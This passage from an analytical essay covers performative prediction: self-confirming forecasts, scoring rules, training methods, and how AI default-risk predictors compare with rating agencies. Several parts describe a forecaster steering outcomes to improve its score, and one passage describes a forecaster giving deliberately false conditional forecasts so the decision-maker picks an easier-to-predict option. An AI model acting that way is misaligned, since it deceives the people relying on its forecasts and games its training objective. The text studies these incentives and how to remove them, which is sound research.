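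One of their examples is an AI that forecasts a bank run for a newspaper. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-confirming, because readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. Under the Brier score, 10% and 90% tie, with an expected loss of 0.09 each. But their formula implies that the AI could do better by forecasting a 100% chance of a run. The true probability would then be 94.6%, and the expected loss 0.054.

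They also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, in which the forecast's influence was random. In 948 completed runs, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. (On this measure, two forecasts that are each certain of a different outcome are 1.41 apart.) These are toy examples, so they show that the errors can be large but not how large they would be in practice.

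For a yes-or-no question such as default, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a scoring rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as they like. But the penalty for the same error then varies enormously with the probability, perhaps from a few cents near one-half to millions of dollars near two-thirds. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can do this in general.

Their rule for yes-or-no questions still favours either the highest or the lowest self-confirming forecast. A designer could presumably make it favour the lowest default risk by attaching larger stakes to high probabilities of repayment. That would build something like Manso's preference for survival into the score.

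### Training a predictor to ignore its influence

How developers train a predictor may matter as much as the score they use. A model trained only on old data cannot have changed that data, so its training does not reward it for steering events. Large language models, for example, learn to predict existing text with a loss equivalent to the logarithmic score. Training can reward steering when developers also score the model on events its own forecasts have influenced.

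One safer method is to retrain the model repeatedly, each time treating the latest outcomes as fixed, much as the rater in the loan example kept correcting its forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues favour such methods because they lead to honest forecasts without rewarding the model for choosing one self-confirming forecast over another. But the outcome then depends on which side of the tipping point the model starts, so chance differences in its first version could determine whether the borrower survives.

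Recent work suggests that many ordinary learning methods behave like this. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a method converges to stability if its average loss approaches that of the best single model for the data that actually appeared. The comparison has to use that data. Oesterheld and colleagues mention earlier work that used the data each model would have produced, and there the methods converged to optimal forecasts instead.

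According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), forecasts are stable under squared error if they match the outcomes they produce across many groups of cases, a demanding form of calibration. But a rater could meet this standard by announcing 33.3% for every borrower like the one in the loan example, so even calibration this thorough does not guarantee a good outcome.

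Another approach is to ask the forecaster what would happen if nobody acted on its forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues describe earlier proposals, including work by Armstrong and O'Rorke, to have an oracle predict hypothetical worlds that it cannot influence. For instance, a developer might seal some of a model's answers so that nobody reads them, and score the model only on those.

In the loan example, this would remove the reward for steering but leave the choice of outcome to the lenders. If they would have refused to lend without a forecast, the model would predict default, and publishing that prediction would confirm their fears. The published forecast could also be slightly wrong. Suppose lenders would charge 120 without a forecast, which implies a default risk of 15.2%. If the model publishes that figure, lenders charge about 118 and the true risk is 13.9%.

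Boeken and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which state what will happen under each possible response. A rater could publish a default risk of 9.1% if lenders charge 110 and 33.3% if they charge 150. Both statements stay true whatever lenders decide. A single bank could then choose 110, but many small lenders would still need a way to coordinate on it.

Conditional forecasts can also be dishonest, because nobody can check the forecast for a response that did not happen. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, one option succeeds 50% of the time and the other 25%, and a decision-maker picks whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster leads the decision-maker to the better option and has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. If the forecaster instead claims that the better option has only a 20% chance of success, the decision-maker picks the worse one, whose outcome is easier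 to predict, and the expected loss falls to 0.19.

Boeken and colleagues propose paying the forecaster mainly for how well the decision turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy. Manso has the opposite priorities, putting accuracy first and the borrower's survival second. Boeken and colleagues also point to work by Hudson in which several forecasters compete and one's gain is another's loss. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation in a model with audits.

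### How far the comparison with rating agencies goes

There can be several accurate forecasts no matter who makes them. If lenders base their charges on an AI model's estimate of default risk, the loan example works the same way, and the model's developer faces the same choice.

An agency publishes one rating for everyone, whereas an AI model may answer thousands of lenders in private. One answer among 1,000 hardly affects the borrower. If the developer scored each answer separately, the model could improve its score only by shifting a forecast near 9.1% by about 0.03 of a percentage point. If all 1,000 lenders used copies of the same model, and the developer adjusted it to improve the copies' combined score, the model would again have the full incentive to steer the outcome.

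Private answers may also do less to coordinate lenders, at least at first, because a lender who does not know what the others have heard cannot use the answer to predict what they will do. Once everyone knows that most lenders consult the same model, they can use its answer to predict each other almost as well as they could with a public rating. Yet the borrower might never see that answer, and rules such as the EU's publication calendar would have no obvious equivalent.

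Agencies also have vaguer incentives than a trained model. Manso quotes a former Moody's executive who called the agency's track record "our bread and butter", but investors judge that record loosely and over many years. A developer can adjust a model thousands of times to improve an exact score, so training is more likely to produce a model that exploits a flaw in that score. Oesterheld and colleagues' results therefore apply more directly to AI predictors than to Moody's.

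Agencies revise ratings slowly, which gives borrowers some protection that a fast model would remove. In the loan example, seven corrections take a forecast from 36% to the point where lending stops. At one correction a quarter, that would take nearly two years, during which the borrower could raise capital or find a lender of last resort. With daily retraining, it would take a week. Fast correction also helps a borrower whose forecast starts below the tipping point, since the forecast would settle at 9.1% just as quickly.

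An agency can also bargain with the borrower, as Moody's did when it secured better merger terms for Enron by threatening a downgrade. Bargaining can improve the borrower's fundamentals, but a model that only returns a number cannot bargain. A model also has no incentive to help the borrower survive unless its developer adds one. The developer could set that incentive far more precisely than an agency can set its fees, but would need to test it on borrowers near a credit cliff.
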